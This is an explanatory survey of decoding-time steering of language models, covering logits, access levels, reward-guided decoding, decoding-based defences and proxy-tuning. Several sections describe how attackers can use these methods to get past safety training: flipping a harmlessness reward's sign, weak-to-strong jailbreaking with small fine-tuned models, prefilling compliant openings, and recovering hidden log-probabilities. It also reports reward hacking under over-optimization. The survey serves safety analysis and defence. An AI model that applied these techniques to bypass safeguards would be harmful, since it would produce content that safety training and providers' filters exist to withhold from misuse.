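# Decoding-time steering of language models: alignment uses, attacks, and what access to logits or weights allows

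## How a model chooses its next token, and who can see or change the choice

Decoding-time steering changes what a language model writes as it writes, without retraining or otherwise altering the model. A language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Someone who can adjust those probabilities, or override the choice that follows from them, can change the tone, subject or safety of an answer. Developers use such methods to make models safer or more useful at low cost, and attackers use them to get answers that safety training would otherwise prevent. What either can do depends largely on their access to the model. A customer typing into a chat window can do much less than someone who has downloaded the model.

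### From scores to words

A token is a word or part of a word, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. Even a space can change the token. An OpenAI help article lists "time" and " time", with a space in front, as two tokens with different numbers.

Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it as follows, where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature:

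P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the results add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "The soup is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability (T = 1) | Log-probability | Probability (T = 0.5) | Probability (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 66.5% | −0.41 | 86.7% | 50.6% |
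| cold | 1 | 24.5% | −1.41 | 11.7% | 30.7% |
| salty | 0 | 9.0% | −2.41 | 1.6% | 18.6% |

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability at temperature 1. A value of 0 means the token is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely. Log-probabilities are convenient because adding those of a sentence's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole sentence, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains.

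A program called the decoder then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It usually samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "The soup is" would continue with "cold" about one time in four. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Lowering the temperature setting makes sampling favour the most likely token more strongly, and raising it makes the probabilities more even, as the last two columns show. Two other common settings exclude the least likely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

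The simplest form of steering adds a number to a token's logit. Adding 2 to the logit of "cold" raises its probability from 24.5% to 70.5%, while "hot" drops to 25.9% and "salty" to 3.5%, even though their logits are unchanged. Most of the more elaborate methods differ mainly in the source of the added number, which may be a function that scores how desirable the text is, or a second model.

It helps to have a measure of how far such a change moves the model, and the usual one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

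D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

The divergence is the average increase in log-probability across tokens, weighted by each token's new probability. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Adding 2 to the logit for "cold" gives a divergence of 0.47, and adding 0.1 gives about 0.001.

### What safety training does to the probabilities

A base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It continues any text it is given, including harmful requests. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. Both models use the same vocabulary, so a researcher can compare their probabilities token by token.

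In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version. The chat model answered 1,000 requests by greedy decoding, and they checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model picked. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Across three pairs of base and aligned models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", and words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models also diverged less as the answer went on.

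The 77.7% figure somewhat overstates how well the base model would do on its own, because at every position it was continuing text that the aligned model had already begun. The finding is useful for the same reason. Once the first few tokens of a refusal are in place, such as an apology, the rest are likely under either model.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how a response's opening words affect whether the response is harmful. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then tested the base model, which has had no safety training. Another model acting as judge rated 68.6% of its outputs harmful when it chose its own opening, and 2.1% when the output had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma 7B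 base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

They also measured the divergence between aligned and base models on text that was harmful from the start, which is closer to the situation an attacker wants to create, and found that it was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment and attribute it to how models are trained. Human-written examples almost never show an answer that starts to comply and then refuses. When a model learns from scores on its own answers, it soon opens nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so it rarely produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical explanation. Late tokens already follow closely from early ones, so the training gradient is small at late positions and most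 of the learning happens where the refusal begins.

These measurements come from small models from 2023 and 2024, and safety training need not be shallow. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, the divergence from the base model on safety questions stays high well past the opening of the response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the difference between the safety-trained model and its untrained counterpart is concentrated around a later point, where the model has assessed the request and commits to a decision. Both results concern the papers' own methods, and divergence shows only that the probabilities changed, so whether attacks fail has to be tested separately. *ShallowDefend* still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but it bases this on the 2024 work by Qi and colleagues.

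Evidence from outside safety research also suggests that a few token choices can account for most of the effect of training. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained in mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Depending on the training method, the base and trained models' next-token probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% or more than 98% of positions. Where the probabilities did change, they mostly shifted among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. Replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices during generation progressively recovered the gains from training, and the reverse swap returned the trained model to base-level performance. Ordinary supervised training, in which the model imitates written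 examples, changed many more positions, so not all fine-tuning is this sparse. Still, the results suggest that steering at decoding time can work because the differences that matter may occur at only a few positions, among tokens that are already plausible.

### Seeing probabilities and changing them

Read access to a model means seeing its next-token probabilities, and write access means changing them or the text they depend on. A service can offer one without the other. For example, it may return log-probabilities but accept no adjustments to them, or it may let the caller ban certain words but return only text.

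The usual labels for access don't clearly separate what someone can read from what they can change. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box (send prompts and see outputs), grey-box (limited access to the model's internals) and white-box (full access). Its grey-box level includes log-probabilities and logits, which evaluators can read, but also a choice of sampling algorithm and fine-tuning on custom data, which let them change what the model outputs. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks that need only output probabilities as white-box. A scale with five levels is more useful for judging what an attacker can do.

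### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the caller sends a prompt and receives text. The caller can ask repeatedly and keep the best answer, or estimate a token's probability from the share of samples in which it comes next. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses up to 16 samples per passage in this way to test where a model came from. That test needs only a rough ranking, pooled over a great many passages. A token with a probability of one in a thousand will seldom appear in 16 samples, so finding the less likely tokens a model could have chosen takes many more.

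At the next level of access, the interface also returns log-probabilities for the top k tokens at each position, where k is typically between 5 and 20. The caller can then see the most probable alternatives to the chosen token. In OpenAI's example, a model classifies a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as "Art" with 97.23% probability, followed by "Sports" with 1.39%. A caller could likewise check how close a model that refused a request came to responding differently.

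These short lists can reveal more than the answer to the question asked. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to models that handle both pictures and text and asked for a one-word answer on whether some object was present. From the top logits for that word, they could predict facts about the object that the question never mentioned, such as its size and material, and longer lists let them recover more. Log-probabilities for identical requests drift a little from one call to the next, but Chauvin and colleagues averaged out this noise and could then detect a change to a model as small as a single step of fine-tuning. They put the cost of hourly monitoring at 14 cents a year, against $146 or more for two methods that rely on the text alone. Read access is therefore valuable to auditors as well as attackers, but the cut-off on list length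 limits what they can learn. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the top tokens of two models to work out what a model was fine-tuned to do, and it runs into problems when each list has only five entries and the lists barely overlap.

The third level adds controls such as logit bias. The caller assigns a token a number between −100 and 100, and the service adds it to the token's logit before sampling, as the developer reference *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias* specifies. A value of −100 in effect bans the token, and 100 in effect forces the model to choose it. Moderate values require trial and error. For a recipe site that wanted more mentions of microwaves, OpenAI found that a bias of 1 often did nothing, 10 brought the word up too often, and 5 worked.

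Prefilling lets the caller write the beginning of the answer, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Create a Message* gives a harmless example in which the caller begins the answer to a multiple-choice question with "The best answer is (", so the model goes straight to a letter. A forced format restricts the answer to a structure the caller defines, such as a form with fixed fields. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes this as constrained decoding, in which the decoder skips any token that would break the structure.

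Providers can later remove such controls. Some Anthropic models do not support prefilling, and the service rejects requests to them that contain a partly written answer. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, says that temperature, top-p and top-k no longer have an effect from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards.

A caller who can both see log-probabilities and change logits can work out values the service doesn't return. Suppose a service accepts logit bias but reveals only the log-probability of the top token. In the soup example, the caller sees −0.41 for "hot". By trying different values, the caller finds that "cold" overtakes "hot" once the bias on "cold" passes 1.0. The log-probability of "cold" must then be −0.41 − 1.0 = −1.41. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) relies on this kind of search, and the number of requests grows only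 slowly with the precision the caller wants.

At the fourth level, the caller gets the full distribution over the vocabulary at every step. A caller who also controls the text so far can ignore the provider's choice of token. They can combine the probabilities with those of another model, pick a token by any rule, add it to the text and request the next distribution. Many steering methods in their basic form assume this level of access, and much of the effort in attacks on commercial services goes into approximating it from a lower level.

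The last level is the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds them can compute every probability exactly and decode however they like. They can also retrain the model or alter its internal activity partway through a calculation, which access to the output alone doesn't allow. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

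### Who runs the decoder

When a provider offers any of the first four levels from its own servers, it runs the model even if the caller influences the decoding. It can check a prompt before the model processes it and the answer before the caller receives it. A sample response in Anthropic's documentation includes a field recording that the service declined a request under its usage policy, in the category "cyber". A separate filter does not depend on the model's tendency to refuse, so it may still catch text produced after steering has overcome the model's refusal. The provider can also close an account or withdraw a feature.

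Someone with a local copy of the weights runs the decoder on their own, and no filter operates unless they install one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers by default do not observe how people use released models and cannot revoke copies already in circulation. Tse and colleagues add that a repaired version helps only where users choose to adopt it. Many people instead use open models through a hosting company, which knows which model it is running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with the host.

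### Marginal risk

None of this shows how much danger a given level of access adds. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that the debate on open models should focus on marginal risk, the extent to which a release raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. In early 2024 they reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly did not measure this. Models have become far more capable since, so their reading of the evidence is dated. Their definition has held up better, and it applies just as well to neighbouring levels of access. A steering method's marginal risk depends on what it lets attackers do that they could not already do with the next lower level of access, or by other means at the same level.

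How much an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, matters can depend heavily on the attacker's access to the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and after six update steps its attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. A steering method that reaches 90% on a downloaded model therefore adds little to what its holder could already do, unless it is much cheaper or takes less skill. The same 90% through a commercial interface would matter a good deal more, because most callers there cannot retrain the model. The rate measures only whether the model answered, not whether the answer was correct or could have been found with a search engine.

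## Reward-guided decoding: steering a frozen model with a score

Reward-guided decoding adds a number from a scoring function to a token's logit, so the adjustment depends on the text so far. The scoring function is usually a reward model, a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model so that its scores predict those choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and it rises to about 88% for an answer that scores 2 points higher.

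Developers more often use reward models to change a model's weights through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out that this training is expensive and that a developer may have to repeat it for new applications, user groups or safety requirements. Reward-guided decoding leaves the weights unchanged but requires extra computation for each answer.

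### The formula behind the methods

Let P₀(y) be the probability that the original model, called the reference model, gives answer y to some prompt, and let r(y) be the answer's reward. Maximizing reward alone would mean always giving the highest-scoring answer, however unnatural. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The goal is to find the distribution P that maximizes

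Σ P(y) · r(y) − β · D(P‖P₀)

The first term is the average reward, D is the KL divergence, and β is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting both terms under one logarithm gives

−β · Σ P(y) · log[ P(y) / ( P₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to one. Dividing it by their sum, Z, fixes that:

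P*(y) = P₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β · log Z − β · D(P‖P*). The first term does not depend on P. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*, so that is where the objective is highest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the same objective, but it moves the model toward P* by changing the weights.

The formula adds r(y)/β to the log-probability of each answer, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller β gives the reward more weight, while a very large β leaves the reference model's probabilities almost unchanged. The table applies the formula to three options.

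| Option | Original probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1, sign of reward flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

With β at 1, the three probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 at a divergence of 0.30, so the objective is about 0.77. Leaving the model unchanged would give an objective of 0.5. Always choosing C would give a reward of 2 but a divergence of 2.30, so the objective would be −0.30.

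The formula works the same way whatever the reward measures. If it measures harmlessness, flipping its sign steers the model towards harm with the same amount of compute. An attacker doesn't need a trained reward model, because the log-ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as the reward. The reference model limits both alignment and attacks, because the formula multiplies that model's existing probabilities. An answer that the model would almost never give therefore needs a very large reward to become likely.

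### Scoring an unfinished answer

The formula applies to whole answers, and there are far too many to score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token answers has about 470 digits. One alternative is to sample a limited number of complete answers and score only those. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A softer version picks one of the N at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and the distribution of its picks approaches P* as N grows.

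The other way is to steer each token as the model writes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a series of decisions in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The reward usually arrives only at the end, so to choose a token correctly, the decoder needs an estimate of the rewards that token is likely to lead to.

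Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, give the exact quantity. For a text s and a candidate next token a, it is

Q(s, a) = β · log E[ exp(r/β) ]

where E is the average over all the ways the reference model might complete the answer after a. The steered probability of a is then proportional to P₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β), the same form as before with Q in place of the reward.

This value can exceed a token's average future reward because steering at later steps will favour the better completions. Suppose two tokens are equally likely. After the first, completions earn 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and after the second they always earn 1. Both average 1, but with β at 1 the first token has a Q of 1.43 and the second a Q of 1. Steering therefore raises the first token's probability from 50% to 61%.

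Computing Q exactly would mean averaging over every possible completion at every step, so practical methods approximate it. The crudest approximation scores the unfinished text with a reward model trained on finished answers, but a fragment can be misleading. A film review that begins "This film is not" looks negative, but it may continue "only funny but moving". A reward model that favors positive reviews could steer the language model away from "not" and so rule out a positive review.

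### From ARGS to learned values

Three methods from 2023 and 2024 shaped later work. Reward-Augmented Decoding, by Deng and Raffel, adjusts token probabilities with a reward model that processes text in one direction, so it can reuse earlier calculations for each new token. ARGS, by Khanov and colleagues, scores each candidate token by adding its log-probability to a weighted reward for the text ending in that token. The reward comes from an ordinary reward model trained on full responses. Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, trains a separate scorer to predict the final reward from a partial response. The scorer can guide the choice of single tokens or of longer blocks of text.

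Chittepu and colleagues compared ARGS and the token-level version of Controlled Decoding on two models with about 3 billion parameters each. For the Llama model, separate reward models rated every token-level method less helpful but more harmless than the unsteered model, and rated Controlled Decoding the most harmless of these methods. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, Controlled Decoding was the strongest token-level method and ARGS still did poorly on helpfulness. The researchers attribute the gap to ARGS scoring fragments with a reward model trained on whole answers. A third method, PARGS, also did poorly. It trains its scorer on fragments but gives each fragment the label of the answer it came from. Those labels are often wrong, because a good opening can belong to a bad answer.

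Bobbili and colleagues ran a test that isolates the value of looking ahead. Small language models had to find the correct path through a graph with several branches leaving one starting point. Only the first choice is hard, and nothing in the text at that point shows whether it was correct. The unsteered models had learned to pick a branch at random and follow it to the end, so on graphs with five branches they were right about 20% of the time. Controlled Decoding raised accuracy to 98.6%, while three methods that retrained the model did no better than chance. The task is artificial, but the result shows that a good estimate of future reward can correct an early mistake that some kinds of training leave in place.

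PITA, proposed by Bobbili and colleagues, learns its estimate without a separate reward model. During training, the system stops at a random point in an answer, then completes it once greedily and several times by sampling. A small guide model learns to predict how often a sampled completion will be preferred to the greedy one, and the decoder uses that prediction to adjust each token's probability. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, PITA raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 69.1% to 77.1%. When the model answered each problem eight times and the most common answer counted, PITA raised accuracy only from 85.8% to 86.2%. Sampling more answers could therefore provide much of PITA's benefit on this test.

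### Searching in blocks and steps

Scoring every candidate token is slow, so much recent work scores longer pieces of text. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) divides the answer into blocks, samples several versions of each and keeps the highest-scoring one before moving on. Its method, AdaSearch, draws most of its samples for the early blocks. With four blocks, for example, it might sample six versions of the first, then three, two and one, while a uniform search would sample three of each.

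AdaSearch beat best-of-30 in 31 of 32 combinations of model and task when both had the same sampling budget. The measure was win rate, or how often a method's answers were preferred to the unsteered model's. The gains varied widely. For Mistral 7B, the win rate rose from 76.7% with best-of-30 to 80.1% with AdaSearch on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 53.7% to 77.2% on maths problems. Sampling more for early blocks also generally worked better than sampling evenly or sampling more for late ones. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the first few tokens largely determine whether an answer is harmful.

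Quamar and colleagues found that the scores of candidate blocks vary most at the start of an answer, which is a reason to sample more there. But they also found that a partial answer's score predicts the final score least well at the start, so AdaSearch makes its most consequential choice using its least reliable scores. The results suggest that this choice is still worth making, at least with these scorers.

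Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, reduce the cost by letting a small model do most of the writing. At each step of a solution, the small model drafts several candidates. A reward model scores them, and the large model computes how likely it would have been to write each one. This takes a single pass per draft, which is much faster than generating the text. In the notation used here, each candidate's adjusted reward is

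r(y) + β · log( P_large(y) / P_small(y) )

The second term corrects for the drafts not coming from the large model. The system picks a candidate at random, favouring high adjusted rewards. If that candidate's adjusted reward is too low, the system discards the drafts and has the large model write new candidates.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter model drafting for a 14-billion-parameter one, and 16 candidates per step, the system accepted 91.5% of the candidates it picked. It produced 51% more steps per second than sampling from the large model alone, and its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. Its solutions also took more steps, so it saved less time per problem, at most 28% across the settings tested. The system wrongly rejected some correct steps from the small model that the large model would have worded differently.

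Geuter and colleagues also prove that the results approach P* as the number of drafts grows. At the β used in the experiments, and with rewards of up to 1, the proof guarantees a divergence below 1 only with more than 10¹⁷ drafts per step. The experiments used at most 256, so the evidence for the method is its measured accuracy and speed rather than this proof.

### Steering with gradients

All of these methods choose among continuations that a model proposes. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, use the reward model to propose tokens as well as score continuations. Their method, GGRO, detects points where the model is uncertain, meaning its probability is spread over many tokens. There, it calculates the gradient of the reward, which estimates how the score would change if a different token were there. It inserts the most promising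 token by this estimate, and the model continues generating until it is uncertain again. GGRO repeats this a few times for each stretch of text and keeps the version with the highest reward.

Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The safety test used harmful requests with the start of a compliant response prefilled, an attack that exploits shallow alignment.

| Method | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Minutes per 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
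|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 6.0% | 44.1% | not reported |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 54.0% | 367 |

GGRO was the most accurate and the fastest of these three methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. On short conversational answers, it was slower than best-of-64, taking 252 minutes for 100 prompts compared with 201. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradients and sampled ordinary continuations instead, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%, so the gradients account for much of the safety gain.

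The gain depends on the models used. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced the attack success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%. Even in the better case, about one in four attacks still succeeded.

These methods also differ in the access they need to the steered model. Best-of-N needs only text, so any customer with a reward model can use it. Blockwise search doesn't need probabilities, but the model must be able to continue a partly written answer. Guided Speculative Inference needs the probability that the steered model assigns to text written by another model. ARGS and PITA need probabilities for candidate tokens at every step and control over which token is chosen, and GGRO needs the full distribution to measure uncertainty.

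### Trading helpfulness against harm

A single reward can hide a conflict between two aims. An assistant that refuses everything is harmless but useless, and one that always complies is the reverse. Developers often combine the aims by subtracting a multiple of a harm score, or cost, from a helpfulness score:

r(y) − λ · c(y)

The number λ sets how much helpfulness the developer will give up to avoid a unit of harm, and developers usually choose it by trial and error. Chittepu and colleagues instead calculate it with Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which starts from a limit on average cost. Raising λ never increases the average cost of P*, so a simple search on a small set of sample prompts finds the lowest λ that meets the limit. An existing method such as best-of-N then uses the combined score.

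In the tests, setting λ below the calculated value broke the limit, and setting it higher reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. Best-of-N with the calculated λ gave the best balance of any decoding-time method. The separate reward models scored it as more helpful than SafeDPO, which fine-tunes the model for safety, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, a more elaborate form of training, did better than all of them.

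GPT-4o-mini's ratings were less favourable. For best-of-N, they barely changed with λ, even when λ was zero and harm carried no penalty. Chittepu and colleagues note that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models' scores. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating overall quality. That is plausible, but the reward models' scores could also reflect differences that matter little to a reader.

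LARA's guarantee covers only methods that choose among complete answers. For token-level methods, the calculated λ is only a reasonable guess. The guarantee also limits the average cost, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. It depends on sample prompts that resemble real use and a cost model that detects harm.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model scores an answer's quality with some error, so choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates favours both good answers and answers the model overrates. Adding candidates makes the most extreme errors larger, and eventually further searching makes answers worse. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

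When Lin and Zhang increased N from 2 to 48 in best-of-N on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the average reward kept climbing. GGRO's accuracy kept rising over a similar range of computing time. They suggest that GGRO is less prone to this problem because it compares fewer than ten candidates at a time. Even if that is right, a longer search could still run into it.

A poor reward can lower accuracy even without an extensive search. Bobbili and colleagues compared two versions of an earlier method called Q#. One learned from the true correctness of each answer and raised accuracy on the maths problems from 69.1% without steering to 78.4%. The other learned from a reward model trained on preferences and lowered accuracy to 67.2%. With eight attempts per question, the drop was larger, from 85.8% to 78.1%.

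The KL penalty did not prevent this. The version with the learned reward had a divergence of 2.48 from the reference model, slightly less than the successful version's 2.65. PITA had a much larger divergence, 6.15, and still improved accuracy. A small divergence limits how much a bad reward can change the output, but it does not ensure that the changes are improvements.

Attackers face the same problem. If they steer with a score for harmful compliance, an extensive search may find text that scores as dangerous but is wrong or useless. A similar scorer used to measure the attack success rate would count such text as a success.

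### Decoding as a defence

A provider can use steering to make its own model harder to misuse. In SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a second copy of the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. For the first few tokens of each answer, the decoder steers by the difference between the two models, raising the probability of tokens that the second copy favours more than the original does. Ordinary decoding then takes over. Steering only these tokens is usually enough because alignment is shallow, meaning that the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses.

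*Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses no second model. At each step, the system calculates the next-token logits twice, once normally and once from only the answer so far, which leaves out the user's request and any text in it designed to defeat the model's safety training. The system then mixes the two sets of logits, giving more weight to the second set when the request makes an unusually large number of next tokens plausible. Liu and colleagues treat such a large number as a sign that helpfulness and safety are in conflict. The system adjusts only the first 30 tokens, and the average time per token rises by about 4%.

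Across five small open models, the defence usually increased refusals of harmful requests. The Llama 2 chat model's refusal rate rose from 75.5% to 92.5% against GCG, an attack that adds a computer-generated string to the request, and from 43.5% to 79.5% against AutoDAN, which generates more natural-looking prompts. Google's Gemma model improved much less against AutoDAN, from 22% to 34%. The warning sign rarely appeared in that test, with only 1% of the measurements reaching twice the normal limit. The defence mostly had little effect on harmless requests, but one model wrongly refused 8% of a set of general instructions, up from 2%.

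These refusal rates are probably overstated, because Liu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a long list, including "As an", "illegal" and "it's important to note that". A harmful answer with a disclaimer would count as a successful defence. The tests also used existing attacks, and an attacker who knew about the defence might look for prompts that do not trigger it.

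Steering that is always on can ruin a model's ordinary answers. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *CARE* with contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits of a deliberately unsafe model from those of the model being protected. At full strength, it reduced the share of harmful responses from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the win rate against a reference model's answers fell to nearly zero, including on requests that had needed no intervention.

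CARE therefore steers only when a separate guard model, which checks the text at intervals, finds a problem. The system holds back the most recent tokens, 40 in the main experiment, before showing them to the user. If the guard model finds a problem, the system deletes the hidden tokens and generates replacements with some form of steering, so the user sees only a delay.

With this arrangement, full-strength contrastive decoding produced harmful responses 4.6% of the time and kept a win rate of 49.6%. Hu and colleagues did slightly better by having the model write a short criticism of its own answer and continue from there, with a harmful response rate of 4.5% and a win rate of 56.0%. Deleting the hidden text and resampling without steering left the harmful response rate at 10.1%, so most of the benefit came from the intervention itself.

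With a larger buffer, the harmful response rate fell to about 1%, but users waited for the equivalent of 120 tokens on average, roughly twice as long as in the main experiment, and quality declined. The system also has to run the guard model throughout, including on the harmless requests that make up most ordinary use.

### Why the defence stays with the provider

None of these defences changes the weights of the model it protects. SafeDecoding adds a second model, Alignment-Enhanced Decoding adds a second calculation, and CARE adds a guard and a buffer. Like a provider's filters, they protect a downloaded copy only if its user installs them.

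Safety training is included in a model's released weights, although fine-tuning can undo it. If a developer relies on decoding-time steering for safety and then releases the weights, the released model is less safe than the one its customers have been using. Safety tests of the hosted service would not reveal this difference, so the developer would have to test the model without its decoding-time defences before release.

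When a provider runs the defence on its own servers, the protection also depends on what the interface returns besides text. If it returns log-probabilities from before the adjustment, callers can see which tokens the defence suppressed. A system like CARE would likewise have to withhold the log-probabilities of text deleted from its buffer, or callers could recover part of that text.

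## Steering a large model with two small ones: proxy-tuning and weak-to-strong jailbreaking

The reward in reward-guided decoding can come from two versions of a small language model, one before and one after further training, instead of from a trained scorer. If the further-trained version gives a token a higher probability than the original does, the decoder raises that token's probability in a large model. The large model then behaves to some extent as if it had received the same training. Developers can use this to turn a base model into an assistant, and attackers can use it to make an aligned model answer harmful requests.

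### The formula and an example

For each candidate token x, the steered probability is

P(x) = P_large(x) · ( P_tuned(x) / P_untuned(x) )^α / Z

All three models receive the same preceding text. As before, dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The number α sets the steering strength. At 0 the large model is unchanged, and at 1 the full ratio applies. In terms of logits, this is the same as adding α times the difference between the two small models' logits to the large model's logit.

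Suppose an aligned large model receives a harmful request, and its first token can start a refusal, start a compliant answer or do something else. A small aligned model gives these options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A copy of the small model fine-tuned to comply gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, so the ratios of the copy's probabilities to the original's are 1/18, 18 and 1.

| First token | Large model alone | Ratio | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 0.5 | Ratios inverted, α = 1 |
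|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 90% | 1/18 | 3.3% | 37.1% | 99.85% |
| Comply | 8% | 18 | 95.4% | 59.4% | 0.03% |
| Other | 2% | 1 | 1.3% | 3.5% | 0.12% |

With α at 1, multiplying gives 0.05, 1.44 and 0.02, and dividing each by their sum, 1.51, gives the fourth column. Swapping the two small models inverts the ratios and makes refusal almost certain. A defender and an attacker therefore need the same access to the large model and the same two small models. They differ only in which small model's probabilities they divide by.

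The result also depends on the large model's own probabilities. If it assigned compliance a probability of 1 in 10,000 and refusal the rest, the same ratios would raise the probability of compliance to only about 3%.

### From DExperts to proxy-tuning

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used this formula to control the tone of a model's output. They fine-tuned a small "expert" model on text with the quality they wanted and a small "anti-expert" on text with the opposite quality. To reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, they trained the expert on online comments that people had rated harmless and the anti-expert on comments rated toxic. They then sampled 25 continuations of each of a set of harmless prompts. Steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 12.8%. Experts about a sixth of the size reduced toxicity as well, but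 the text was less fluent. An automated classifier judged toxicity, but human raters also found the steered text less toxic.

In the same paper, Liu, Sap and colleagues applied the formula with experts trained on positive and negative film reviews, which raised the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 50% to 94%. Reversing the sign of α lowered it to 4%. Steering was less effective on prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, where only 36% of the steered continuations were positive.

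They also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's commercial interface, which at the time returned the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. The decoder could choose only among those 100, but the share of prompts with a toxic continuation still fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

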